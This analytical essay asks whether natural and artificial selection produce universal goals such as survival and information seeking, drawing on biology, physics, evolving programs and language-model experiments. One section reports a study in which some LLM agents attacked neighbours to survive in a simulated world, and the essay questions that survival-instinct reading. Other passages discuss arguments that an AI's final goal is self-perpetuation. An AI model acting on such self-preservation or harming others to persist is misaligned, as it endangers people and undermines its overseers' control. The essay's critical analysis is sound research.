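Free information can't lower the expected success of an agent that faces nature alone, because the agent can always ignore it. But if collecting information uses resources, ignoring it afterward doesn't recover them. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, show that an organism does better not to collect such information if only one action leaves any offspring, if only one observation is possible, or if the organism can't respond to what it might observe. In each case the information changes nothing, so collecting it leaves the organism worse off by exactly the resources it used.

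Field and Bonsall apply this to sleep. It is easy to explain why an animal rests when moving is dangerous or pointless, but harder to explain why a sleeping animal also responds less to its surroundings. They suggest that responding less is beneficial when nothing relevant will happen, and that other functions of sleep may have evolved later. This explanation is possible, but it assumes that the animal already knows it is safe, which it can't check once it stops watching.

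How many offspring an organism can give up for information and still benefit depends on the organism. *The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* models viruses that can either lie dormant in a bacterium or copy themselves and burst it. A virus that collects information before choosing beats one with a fixed strategy if both release 15 new viruses per burst. It loses once collecting the information reduces its own release below a threshold between 12 and 13, which is 13 to 20 per cent fewer.

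Each improvement in information also tends to bring a smaller gain than the last. In the model of cell metabolism in *From bit to it*, each extra bit about the amount of glucose outside the cell roughly halves the remaining shortfall in growth. A cell growing 8 per cent below its maximum would gain about 4 percentage points from the next bit and 2 from the one after. If each bit takes the same resources to obtain, the cell should stop improving its sensors well before they are perfect.

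Information can harm an agent when rivals adjust to what it knows, even if acquiring the information uses no resources. *The value of information in signals and cues* (Lachmann, 2013) describes a game in which two females choose between males, and one of the females has lower average fitness after gaining information. She would do better if she could commit to choosing by a coin toss, but once she can tell which male is better, she is tempted to choose him.

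### The energy cost of a bit

Physics does set a minimum price for handling information. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 holds 0 after erasure, whichever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls and the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much:

heat per erased bit ≥ kT × ln 2

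The minimum heat released by erasing one bit is about 0.69 *kT*, or 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Antoine Bérut and colleagues came close to this minimum in 2012 with a microscopic bead in a laser trap. A computation that never discards information can in principle avoid releasing this heat, but an agent that keeps observing with a finite memory must eventually erase something.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is tiny compared with what organisms and computers use. Breaking down one molecule of ATP releases around 20 *kT*, enough to erase nearly 30 bits, and a bacterium uses billions of these molecules each time it divides. Sensing takes a lot of energy because organisms must build and run receptors, nerves and brains. A chip that draws 700 watts and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second uses about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit per operation, although each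 operation handles many bits.

Landauer's limit would matter more to an agent that computed very efficiently. At 3 kelvin it could erase 100 times as many bits with the same energy as at 300 kelvin, so it would have a reason to move somewhere cold, whatever it was computing. (Refrigeration wouldn't help, since it would use at least as much energy as it saved.) Agents with different final goals would then share an instrumental goal because of physics. But this applies only to agents that want to compute a great deal and already do so near the limit, and it doesn't affect what they compute.

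### Selection as Bayesian inference

Lloyd (2025), in *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference*, connects energy with information more directly. His organisms draw energy from a source that varies between several states. The best way to prepare for those states depends on how likely each one is, so any way of preparing corresponds to an implicit guess at the probabilities, even in an organism with no brain. If the true probabilities are *p* and the implicit ones are *q*, the organism loses on average

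lost work = kT × Σ p × ln(p/q)

If the source is in its first state 90 per cent of the time, an organism prepared for a 90/10 split loses nothing, while one prepared for a 50/50 split loses 0.37 *kT* per round. The 0.37 is the plants' 0.53 bits converted to natural logarithms.

Lloyd then assumes that organisms reproduce in proportion to the energy they turn into work. If so, he argues, the lineages' shares of the population change by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs. The rule multiplies our confidence in each hypothesis by the probability of what happened under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they total 1. If the two lineages start with equal shares, the better-prepared one makes up 97.5 per cent of the population after nine rounds in the first state and one in the second. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two hypotheses would, after the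 same ten rounds, be 97.5 per cent confident in the one corresponding to that lineage.

Others had already noticed that the equations for selection and for Bayesian updating have the same form. Lloyd adds the link to energy, which depends heavily on his assumption about reproduction. Selection matches Bayesian updating exactly only if growth equals the work divided by *kT*. If the same work produced only half as much growth, the better-prepared lineage would still take over, but more slowly than Bayes's rule predicts. The organisms in his model also don't compete for the same energy. When organisms do compete for energy, as yeasts do for sugar, selection can favour speed over efficiency.

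The inference also takes place in the population. Each organism can keep fixed settings for life and learn nothing, while the population's average guess improves as badly prepared lineages shrink. Lloyd distinguishes the energy in his argument from Friston's free energy, which compares the two sets of probabilities in the opposite order. Even where the argument works, it concerns beliefs rather than goals, since two agents could agree on every probability and still want opposite things.

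### What theorems about regulators and agents imply

Several older results concern what a successful regulator must be like. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, formulated the law of requisite variety in the 1950s. Imagine eight possible disturbances which, under any one response, would lead to eight different outcomes. A regulator with two responses has to use the same response for at least four of the disturbances, so it can't reduce the number of outcomes below four. Only a regulator with eight responses can hold the outcome constant. In bits,

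uncertainty of outcome ≥ uncertainty of disturbance − variety of responses

or 3 − 1 = 2 bits for the regulator with two responses. The variety of its responses helps only if it can tell the disturbances apart. Rivoire and Leibler therefore give the law as a limit on information: what a regulator learns about a disturbance can't be worth more for control than the mutual information between the disturbance and its measurement. The plants that sense for themselves break this limit if we apply it to a single plant's signal, since together they acquire more accurate information than any of them has.

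In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem, claiming that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved only that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. They call this fixed matching of responses to states a model. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees has a model in this sense, though it can't predict anything.

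The theorem also doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces. A heating system that always keeps a room at 50 degrees scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20, because both outcomes are perfectly predictable. A regulator with eight responses could use them to protect a person or to harm one, and Ashby's law would apply either way.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls results like these "selection theorems". His 2021 essay *Selection Theorems* proposes looking for theorems about the kinds of agent that natural selection, machine-learning training or markets will favour. He asks which parts of an agent represent its goals and its picture of the world, how those parts connect, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them. He calls this the agent's "type signature".

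Coherence theorems are his main example. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink it started with, three pennies poorer. Under certain assumptions, an agent that avoids all such sure losses behaves as if it were maximising some expected utility. But an agent that consistently ranks tea first and one that consistently ranks juice first both avoid the loss. Selection against waste would favour both over the agent with circular preferences, and the theorems give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

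Wentworth acknowledges that the assumptions are too strong for humans and many other real agents. An agent with internal states, for instance, may avoid waste by balancing several utility functions without having a single one. In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argues that we can't predict how an agent will behave from coherence alone. He says we need a further premise, such as that there is a resource like money that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. A later commenter on *Selection Theorems* reports seeing little research on such theorems in the couple of years after it appeared.

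Kelly's result, which Wentworth also counts as a selection theorem, comes closest to predicting a goal. Among gamblers who reinvest everything, those who bet as if they were maximising the average logarithm of their money will almost certainly end up richest. Money is special in this result only because the contest defines success as having the most money. A gambler who wants to give it all away after fifty years should bet the same way until then as one who wants to be rich, so we couldn't tell their final goals apart by watching them bet.

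### Is seeking knowledge universal?

These results support the prediction that agents will tend to gather information when it could change what they do and improve the outcome enough to justify the resources spent getting it. This applies to a great many agents and doesn't require selection, since a planner with almost any final goal can weigh the improvement against the resources. Bostrom attached similar conditions to cognitive enhancement.

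The argument doesn't cover every agent that lasts. Morris supports the claim of universality with a table of cognitive abilities in plants, slime moulds, octopuses, economies and other systems. Researchers had looked for cognition in these systems, so the table doesn't show how often lasting systems lack it or lose it. Wentworth notes that animals that stay in one place don't usually evolve brains, which fits Bostrom's example of the sea squirt. A system can also have a sense without trying to improve it, as when a thermostat uses the same sensor for decades.

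Likewise, extra computation is worth the resources it uses only if it leads to a better action soon enough to matter. An agent with limited computing power may do better by following a simple rule or a built-in proxy goal than by working out every consequence.

The argument that agents will seek broad knowledge is strongest for agents that don't yet know what they will need it for. In Wentworth's stronger version of the good regulator theorem, an agent stores a summary of its observations before it learns which of many tasks it has. If the tasks are varied enough, the agent can do as well as possible on all of them only by keeping everything its observations reveal about the relevant part of the world. General-purpose AI models are in a similar position, because developers train them before knowing what users will ask. A machine built for a single task that never changes has no such reason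 to learn more than the task requires.

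## What evolution has produced in organisms and in software

According to step 3 of the derivation, selection produces behaviour that raises a universal measure of fitness. Nobody has found such a measure, but we can still check whether lineages with very different histories end up seeking the same things, as they should if physics pushes them all towards the same behaviour. Biologists have argued for decades about how often this happens, and researchers can now also watch programs and language models evolve.

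### Convergence and its limits

Distantly related lineages often evolve similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated in 1977 that eyes had evolved at least 40 times. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens that focuses light on a retina, although their last common ancestor had at most simple patches of light-sensitive cells. Tuna, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have bodies that taper at both ends, because that shape reduces drag in water.

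Physics causes some convergence directly. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. Oxygen crosses a bacterium one micrometre wide in about a quarter of a millisecond, but it would need about seven hours to cross a centimetre of still water. A large, active animal therefore can't rely on oxygen soaking in through its skin. Vertebrates pump blood, while insects carry air to their tissues through branching tubes. Size also constrains skeletons. If an animal doubled in every dimension, its weight would increase eightfold but the cross-section of its leg bones only fourfold, so each square centimetre of bone would carry twice the load. Any lineage that becomes large must solve these problems, but physics doesn't imply that a lineage will become large, and most organisms are still microbes.

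The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argued in his 2003 book *Life's Solution* that there are few ways for living things to work well and that evolution keeps finding them, so something like human intelligence was almost bound to appear. Crows, apes, dolphins and octopuses give his argument some support, because they all learn flexibly and solve new problems. But only one lineage has produced advanced technology in nearly four billion years. And although eyes evolved many times, those origins were not fully independent, because animals inherited the same family of light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor.

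A list of convergences also leaves out the lineages that faced the same problem and evolved differently. In WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, the biologist Jonathan Losos says that convergence and its absence are both common, and that listing more examples of either is no longer useful. He thinks biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

All these cases come from one planet, so we can't infer from them what evolution does everywhere. The Conversation's *What evolutionary theory can teach us about the appearance of aliens* points out that eyes and limbs might never appear elsewhere, however often they have evolved here. Its writer and other biologists tried to predict alien life by combining the theory of natural selection with evidence of how complex organisms arose on Earth. They reason that anything that looks designed for a purpose must have gone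 through selection or been made by something that did. A molecule that always copied itself perfectly could not improve, because its copies would never vary.

Complex organisms also need parts that work together, although selection usually favours parts that copy themselves at the expense of others. On Earth, lineages have overcome this conflict only under strict conditions. A human body, for example, grows from a single cell, so a skin cell carries the same genes as the eggs or sperm and gains nothing by reproducing on its own. The group therefore predicts that complex aliens would consist of units within units, as an ant colony is made of ants and each ant is made of cells, with something at each level that keeps the parts' interests aligned.

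These predictions concern how organisms are put together. The group doesn't predict that aliens will be intelligent, live long or gather resources beyond their needs, and it doesn't claim that life must become complex. So even a careful attempt to apply the theory of selection to life anywhere yields nothing like Bostrom's list of goals.

### One population in twelve

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the history of life were rewound and run again. He expected it to take a path "radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). Biologists call evolution's dependence on earlier events contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* gives one reason it could matter so much. If a mutation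 helps only organisms that already carry certain other mutations, what a lineage can evolve next depends on which mutations it happened to get first.

National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes an experiment that is somewhat like rerunning a planet's history on a small scale. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move some of each population into fresh broth. The broth contains a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present.

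Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) report in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* that for more than 30,000 generations none of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500 one population had evolved the ability, and it became larger and more diverse. Blount and his colleagues revived frozen ancestors of that population and let them evolve again. Later ancestors were more likely than early ones to produce citrate users, so an earlier mutation had apparently made the ability more likely to evolve. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years the ability had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

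How rarely *E. coli* evolves citrate use depends partly on the conditions. In 2016, Minnich, Hovde and a colleague reported that it happens within about 100 generations when the conditions select for it directly, and *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) discusses how to interpret Lenski's result in light of that finding. Lenski's flasks get fresh glucose every day, so bacteria there can also get ahead by using glucose faster.

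The other populations are at least as relevant to a supposed drive for resources. In *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found that three of them had evolved to grow best on glucose only when citrate, which helps them take up iron, was present. Only one of the twelve populations gained a new food, but all of them lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, within the first 2,000 generations (reported by Lenski's group in 2001). The broth contained no ribose, and the bacteria grew slightly faster without the genes for using it.

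*Microbial Experimental Evolution* reports that all twelve populations did become better at growing in their broth and were still adapting after 61,500 generations. This supports a local version of step 3, in which selection in a constant environment raises success in that environment. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) concludes that outcomes often repeat in such experiments if we describe them broadly, for instance by which genes changed rather than by the exact mutations. Survival and resource acquisition are also broad descriptions, so a defender of step 3 can accept that the details of evolution are unpredictable and still expect these general tendencies in every lineage.

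### Giving up survival, food and nerves

Most animals flee from danger, eat when they can and heal their wounds. But selection has also removed these traits in lineages that reproduce more without them.

A sockeye salmon spends years escaping predators, then stops eating, swims up its home river, spawns and dies within weeks. Eric Charnov and William Schaffer showed in 1973 when selection favours a life like this. Counting only females, let *P* be the chance that a mother lives to breed again and *C* the chance that an egg becomes a breeding adult. Selection favours a single fatal spawning if

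extra eggs > P / C

A sockeye lays around 3,500 eggs, about half of them female. If 1 egg in 2,000 becomes a breeding adult and 5 per cent of mothers would live to spawn again, more than 100 extra eggs are enough to outweigh the loss of that chance. If half the mothers would live to spawn again, it would take more than 1,000.

The salmon is compatible with Bostrom's account, since it protects itself for as long as survival helps it to spawn. It is harder to reconcile with Berglas's claim that existence is the "super goal" of every agent, and some worker ants are harder still. Each evening, a few workers of the Brazilian species *Forelius pusillus* stay outside to seal the nest entrance with sand, and few of them survive the night. Workers pass on their genes only through relatives, so selection can favour this habit if it protects the nest. Similarly, a group of identical programs could lose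 one copy without serious harm to the group.

Berglas could correctly reply that the colony and its genes persist even though the worker doesn't, but his prediction then depends on what we count as the agent. For an AI system, the agent could be the running program, the stored weights or the company that sells access to them, and each of these could last at the expense of the others.

Evolution does not always favour intelligence, and some parasites have lost their nerve cells altogether. Myxozoans, which live inside fish and other animals, descend from relatives of jellyfish that had nerve cells and a gut. Myxozoans have neither, and many consist of only a few cells. One species that infects salmon, *Henneguya salminicola*, has even lost the DNA of its mitochondria, the parts of a cell that use oxygen to release energy. Biologists have described more than 2,000 species of myxozoan, so the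 group has done well without nerve cells. Nerve tissue uses a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. A parasite surrounded by food may leave more offspring if it uses its energy to reproduce instead of to maintain nerve tissue.

Such losses can also be convergent. Tapeworms have also lost their gut, and so has the barnacle *Sacculina*, which begins life as a swimming larva and then grows root-like threads through a crab's body. Free-living animals can lose the ability to eat too. Adult mayflies have no working mouthparts and live for a few hours or days on reserves they stored when young.

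Growth and survival can require opposite behaviour. When the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* runs short of food, it can build a tough spore inside itself, then burst to release it. The spore survives heat and drought that would kill an active cell, but it doesn't feed or grow until it detects nutrients.

### Programs that copy themselves

Experimenters can repeat evolution in software as often as they like and choose what the environment rewards. A single population that gets simpler under selection refutes the claim that selection always favours intelligence. It is harder to show that a trait is universal, because it may evolve in every run only as a result of the chosen programming language or rules. Simple programs can't foresee anything, so experiments with them test what selection does without planning, which is where the derivation differs from Omohundro's argument.

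In 1967 Sol Spiegelman's group put a virus's RNA in a test tube with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a sample into a fresh tube. Shorter strands finish copying sooner, so by the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length and could no longer infect bacteria.

The ecologist Thomas Ray found something similar around 1990 in Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs copy themselves with occasional errors. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the programs competed for processing time and memory and evolved parasitism and symbiosis. Ray had started with one program of 80 instructions. Soon there were programs of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used a neighbour's instead. They reproduced faster than complete programs, but only while complete programs were nearby.

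Tierra gave its programs no task, and shorter, less complete programs could do better. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra running time for performing certain calculations. Lenski and three colleagues reported in 2003 that 23 of 50 Avida populations evolved the hardest of these, which compares two strings of binary digits and marks where they match. When the researchers rewarded only that calculation, and not the simpler ones that served as intermediate steps, none of 50 populations evolved it.

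Ray and the Avida team each started with a self-copying program written by a person. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started with 131,072 short tapes of 64 random characters each, a few of which happened to be instructions in a very simple programming language. The computer repeatedly joined two tapes chosen at random, ran them as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated them. Nothing in the setup measured or rewarded success. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

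Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that these programs arise mostly because tapes interact and change one another, rather than by random mutation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, correct this in *BFF*. They used a test that detects a self-copying program when it first appears, even if it never spreads. The original system went through about 5 million programs on average to produce one, while random tapes with a better mix of characters produced one in about every 94,000. The programs still need interaction to take over, because each needs another tape to copy itself onto.

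These runs fit Berglas's principle well, since no program had the goal of persisting, yet self-copying programs filled the tapes by overwriting the rest. But self-copying programs never appeared in another language, SUBLEQ, even after billions of executions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, and these often took over once added. The shortest had 60 characters, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance. Whether self-copying programs arise can therefore depend on the language.

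One variant also produced a simple form of self-protection. All the code lay on one long tape, and the computer could start running it at any point. Successful programs tended to begin with a long stretch of code that did nothing. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that this made the computer less likely to start in the middle of the working part, where starting usually caused an error. Longer programs make fewer copies, so the protection was useful only up to a point.

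### A survival instinct learned from text?

Large language models behave in far more complicated ways than these programs, and some of them appear to defend their own existence. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food. On a 30 by 30 grid, agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from food, and died if they ran out. They could share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

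In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another, an agent had instructions to fetch treasure, with a warning that crossing the poison in its path would kill it. The table gives the share of trials in which an agent attacked in the first test or obeyed in the second.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was playing a game | Obeyed when the path was poisoned | Obeyed when the path was safe |
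|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

Masumori and Ikegami call the attacks evidence of genuine survival instincts. But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. Three models walked into the poison every time. GPT-4o-mini often failed to fetch the treasure even when the path was safe, so its failures when poison was in the path may not reflect caution.

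The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per test. If so, GPT-4o's fall from 83 to 17 per cent means it attacked in five trials and then in one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami see the fall as a sign that the original attacks were more than strategic play. It could equally mean that GPT-4o continues whatever kind of story its instructions seem to describe.

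More importantly, the models hadn't evolved in this world. An agent could reproduce, but its offspring ran on the same model with the same general instructions, so there were no inherited differences between model versions for selection to act on. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about danger and scarcity that evolution helped to shape. Selection may therefore be part of the explanation, but it acted on the people who wrote the text. A model trained on different writing might behave differently in the same world.

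### Language models under selection

Testing step 3 requires agents that inherit differences, and the less successful ones have to disappear. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up these conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Agents started with 1,000 units of money, and in each of 25 rounds they each received 100 units for answering an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. Nobody told the agents about the payments or bankruptcy, so they couldn't plan for either.

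Over ten runs of each market, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where agents paid for mistakes and fell from 37 to 10 per cent where they paid for tokens. In the token market, an agent that writes 309 tokens, the average at the start, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. One that writes 160, the average at the end, loses 60 units a round and lasts 16 rounds. Instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" therefore spread, and accuracy fell because the model calculates badly when it doesn't write out its working.

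Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the rewording tends to produce more careful instructions. Selection for short answers lowered accuracy. The same model became much better or much worse at arithmetic depending on the market's prices. The researchers didn't test for a survival drive, and the agents had no way to resist removal.

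In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) let whole models reproduce, all of them tiny, with at most about 1.2 million weights. Each model wrote out a text that served both as a program for training its offspring and as the material the offspring learned to write. Mistakes in the writing were the mutations. In a population of 100, each with the same amount of computation for itself and its offspring, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations.

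Hintze also followed single lineages. In one, he selected for accurate copying that used little computation, and the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. In the process, the model lost its attention layer, the part that lets a language model relate each piece of a text to earlier pieces. It could reproduce its text without attention by storing which character belonged in which position, so it lost a more general ability, much as myxozoans lost nerves. Another lineage carried 100 facts that didn't affect selection, and after 300 steps it answered only 84 of the questions about them correctly. He selected a third for skill at a simple game of catching falling blocks, and it played perfectly after 107 steps.

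In another experiment, the models copied their weights directly, and the copying program added random mutations. In twelve populations, a two-character mutation disabled the line of code that added them, and every later copy was exact. This resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity, but the models had no goals to protect. Exact copies spread because they carried no new harmful mutations. Exact copying also preserved poor play in the block game, where models in this experiment handled at most 60 per cent of trials on average.

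Selection can even improve a chosen measure until the population dies out. In an early run, Hintze picked parents by how little computation they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 places for parents in generation 17. Those offspring couldn't copy themselves, and the population died out in generation 18. A sterile type can spread this way when somebody chooses the parents by a single trait, but not under natural selection. Step 3 held for the measure Hintze had chosen, which didn't track persistence.

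## Whether a selected agent wants what it was selected for

Step 4 of the derivation infers from agents' behaviour that they want what selection favoured. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market are a simple counterexample. Those that wrote little lasted longest, but they weren't trying to avoid bankruptcy, because nobody had told them it could happen. It is harder to say whether step 4 holds for more advanced agents, because they might work out what helps them survive.

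### Is self-perpetuation the only goal?

Freestone's essay *There is only one goal or drive* reverses Bostrom's account. Like Berglas, Freestone argues that staying in existence is the final goal and that everything else an AI does, such as managing someone's schedule, is only a means to it.

Freestone's main example is the bacterium *Aliivibrio fischeri*, which lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds the bacteria sugar, and their glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium releases a signalling substance and glows only when a lot of it has built up, which normally means the bacterium is inside a squid. Freestone says it would be backward to treat self-perpetuation as a by-product of the glowing.

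This is right as history, since the glow presumably spread because it helped the bacteria leave more copies. But the same bacteria glow in a crowded laboratory flask, where no squid feeds them and the light only uses up energy. They respond to the concentration of the signal, whether or not glowing helps them persist. If wanting an outcome means choosing actions by how well they bring it about, the bacteria don't want to persist.

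Freestone also argues that self-perpetuation has priority because an agent can persist without any other goal but can't pursue another goal without persisting. That makes persistence a precondition for pursuing other goals, which is different from being a goal itself. A chess player can breathe without playing chess and can't play chess without breathing, but breathing isn't the reason for playing.

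Freestone admits that the claim is tautological, and that some things pursue behaviour that destroys them. Predators can eat so many prey that their own numbers collapse, and a parasite can be virulent enough to wipe out its host and itself. Freestone also imagines an AI that kills everyone in pursuit of a doomed project and then stops because nobody is left to run the power stations. But such an AI would have been pursuing something other than its own persistence, which contradicts the claim that there is only one goal.

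### Organisms carry out adaptations

The standard reply to arguments like Freestone's comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce. In 2007, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point to readers interested in AI.

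For most of human history, for example, sweet foods were scarce and full of energy, so people who liked them tended to do better. They passed on a liking for the taste, which depends on receptors on the tongue. Saccharin activates those receptors but provides no energy, and people who know this still find it sweet and pleasant. An agent that wanted only energy, or only descendants, would lose interest in saccharin once it learned what saccharin was.

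Sex is a similar case. Couples who use contraception know that sex can produce children. Contraception can help parents raise the children they already have, but many people use it to have fewer children than they could raise, or none. Similarly, few men try to donate as much sperm as they can, although it is an unusually easy way to have descendants.

In both cases, two outcomes that used to occur together can now occur separately, so we can see which one people pursue. Before artificial sweeteners existed, watching people eat would not have shown whether they wanted sweetness or energy.

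A defender of step 4 could reply that reliable contraception is only a few generations old, and that if some people have an inherited desire for children as well as for sex, that desire may spread. This is possible, but it is a prediction about people after more selection. It doesn't imply that people alive now want as many descendants as possible.

### Why selection favours proxies

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that if an agent understood perfectly how its actions affected its number of descendants, wanting only descendants would be strictly better for its fitness than also liking food and sex. The paper concludes that animals evolved these other likings to make up for gaps in their understanding. Selection can easily adjust how much people like carrots, but building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would be extremely hard, and people can't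 learn such things for themselves in time. Samuelson and Swinkels cite earlier work by the economist Arthur Robson, who pointed out that an individual has too few descendants to learn much from them by trial and error.

In their model, an animal has one chance to accept or reject something, such as food. It survives to breed with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It doesn't observe these probabilities directly, but has a noisy signal of each, and it must use the same rule to interpret both. Let δ be its estimate of *p* − *q*. If breeding is worth 1 to the animal and eating is worth *y* for its own sake, it eats when

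y + δ > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that fitness is highest when *y* satisfies

average of (p − q) in the cases where δ = −y, equals 0

This means the animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average. An animal with no liking for food is undecided when the two options look equal to it. So having no liking for food is best only if the options really are equal, on average, when they look equal to the animal.

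For example, suppose *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the animal can judge it exactly. The true value of *q* is always one-third, but the animal's signal of it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. An animal that cares only about breeding then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. The best value of *y* is one-third, and an animal with that liking for food succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time. An animal that knew *q* would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time, so the liking recovers nearly half of what the animal loses by not knowing *q*.

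The animal in this example overestimates its chances without food, but the result doesn't require this bias. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, the animal is right on average about both options, but selection still favours a built-in dislike of accepting because the animal misjudges the close cases.

How much an animal likes an action doesn't show how much the action contributes to reproduction. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well. Samuelson and Swinkels infer from the pleasure of sex that people are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

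Their theory also explains why temptation depends on what is in front of us. Our ancestors could often judge whether a hunting trip was too dangerous, but not whether next year would bring a famine. Feeling worse when they left available food uneaten was therefore useful, because it pushed them to eat the food without also pushing them into dangerous hunts. A person with such feelings may avoid a steakhouse even when sure of ordering the salad. This person's liking for a salad changes with the other food on offer, whereas Omohundro expected advanced systems to express their goals clearly as utility functions.

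What people want can also differ from what they enjoy. Psychologists report that people routinely expect more satisfaction from their choices than they get. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* that this gap may have evolved to solve a problem in how people weigh the present against the future.

### A learner that does better with a different goal

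Researchers have also tested in simulations whether a limited agent does best when fitness is its goal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues used agents that learn to maximize a number called reward. They defined fitness separately, as the total food an agent ate in its life, and searched for the reward that produced the highest fitness across a range of environments. One option was to reward the agent only for eating, so the search could have found that fitness was the best goal.

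In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. They tried 54,000 rewards, and the best one favoured opening boxes as well as eating. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward still opened boxes during that time, so they already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

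With the best reward that depended only on eating, agents mostly waited beside one box until it closed. With the best reward overall, they ran back and forth and ate from both. Some rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

The second experiment had a larger effect. The agent was in a small maze with three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. The agent couldn't see the worm until it got there, and when it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The reward could combine eating with novelty, meaning actions the agent hadn't recently taken in that place. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

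| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent that cared only about eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned as if its present position and sensations were enough to predict what would happen next, so it couldn't consider which corridors it had just visited. It therefore expected food where it had found food before, and in most runs it got stuck. An agent with the best reward made the same mistake, but its liking for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor.

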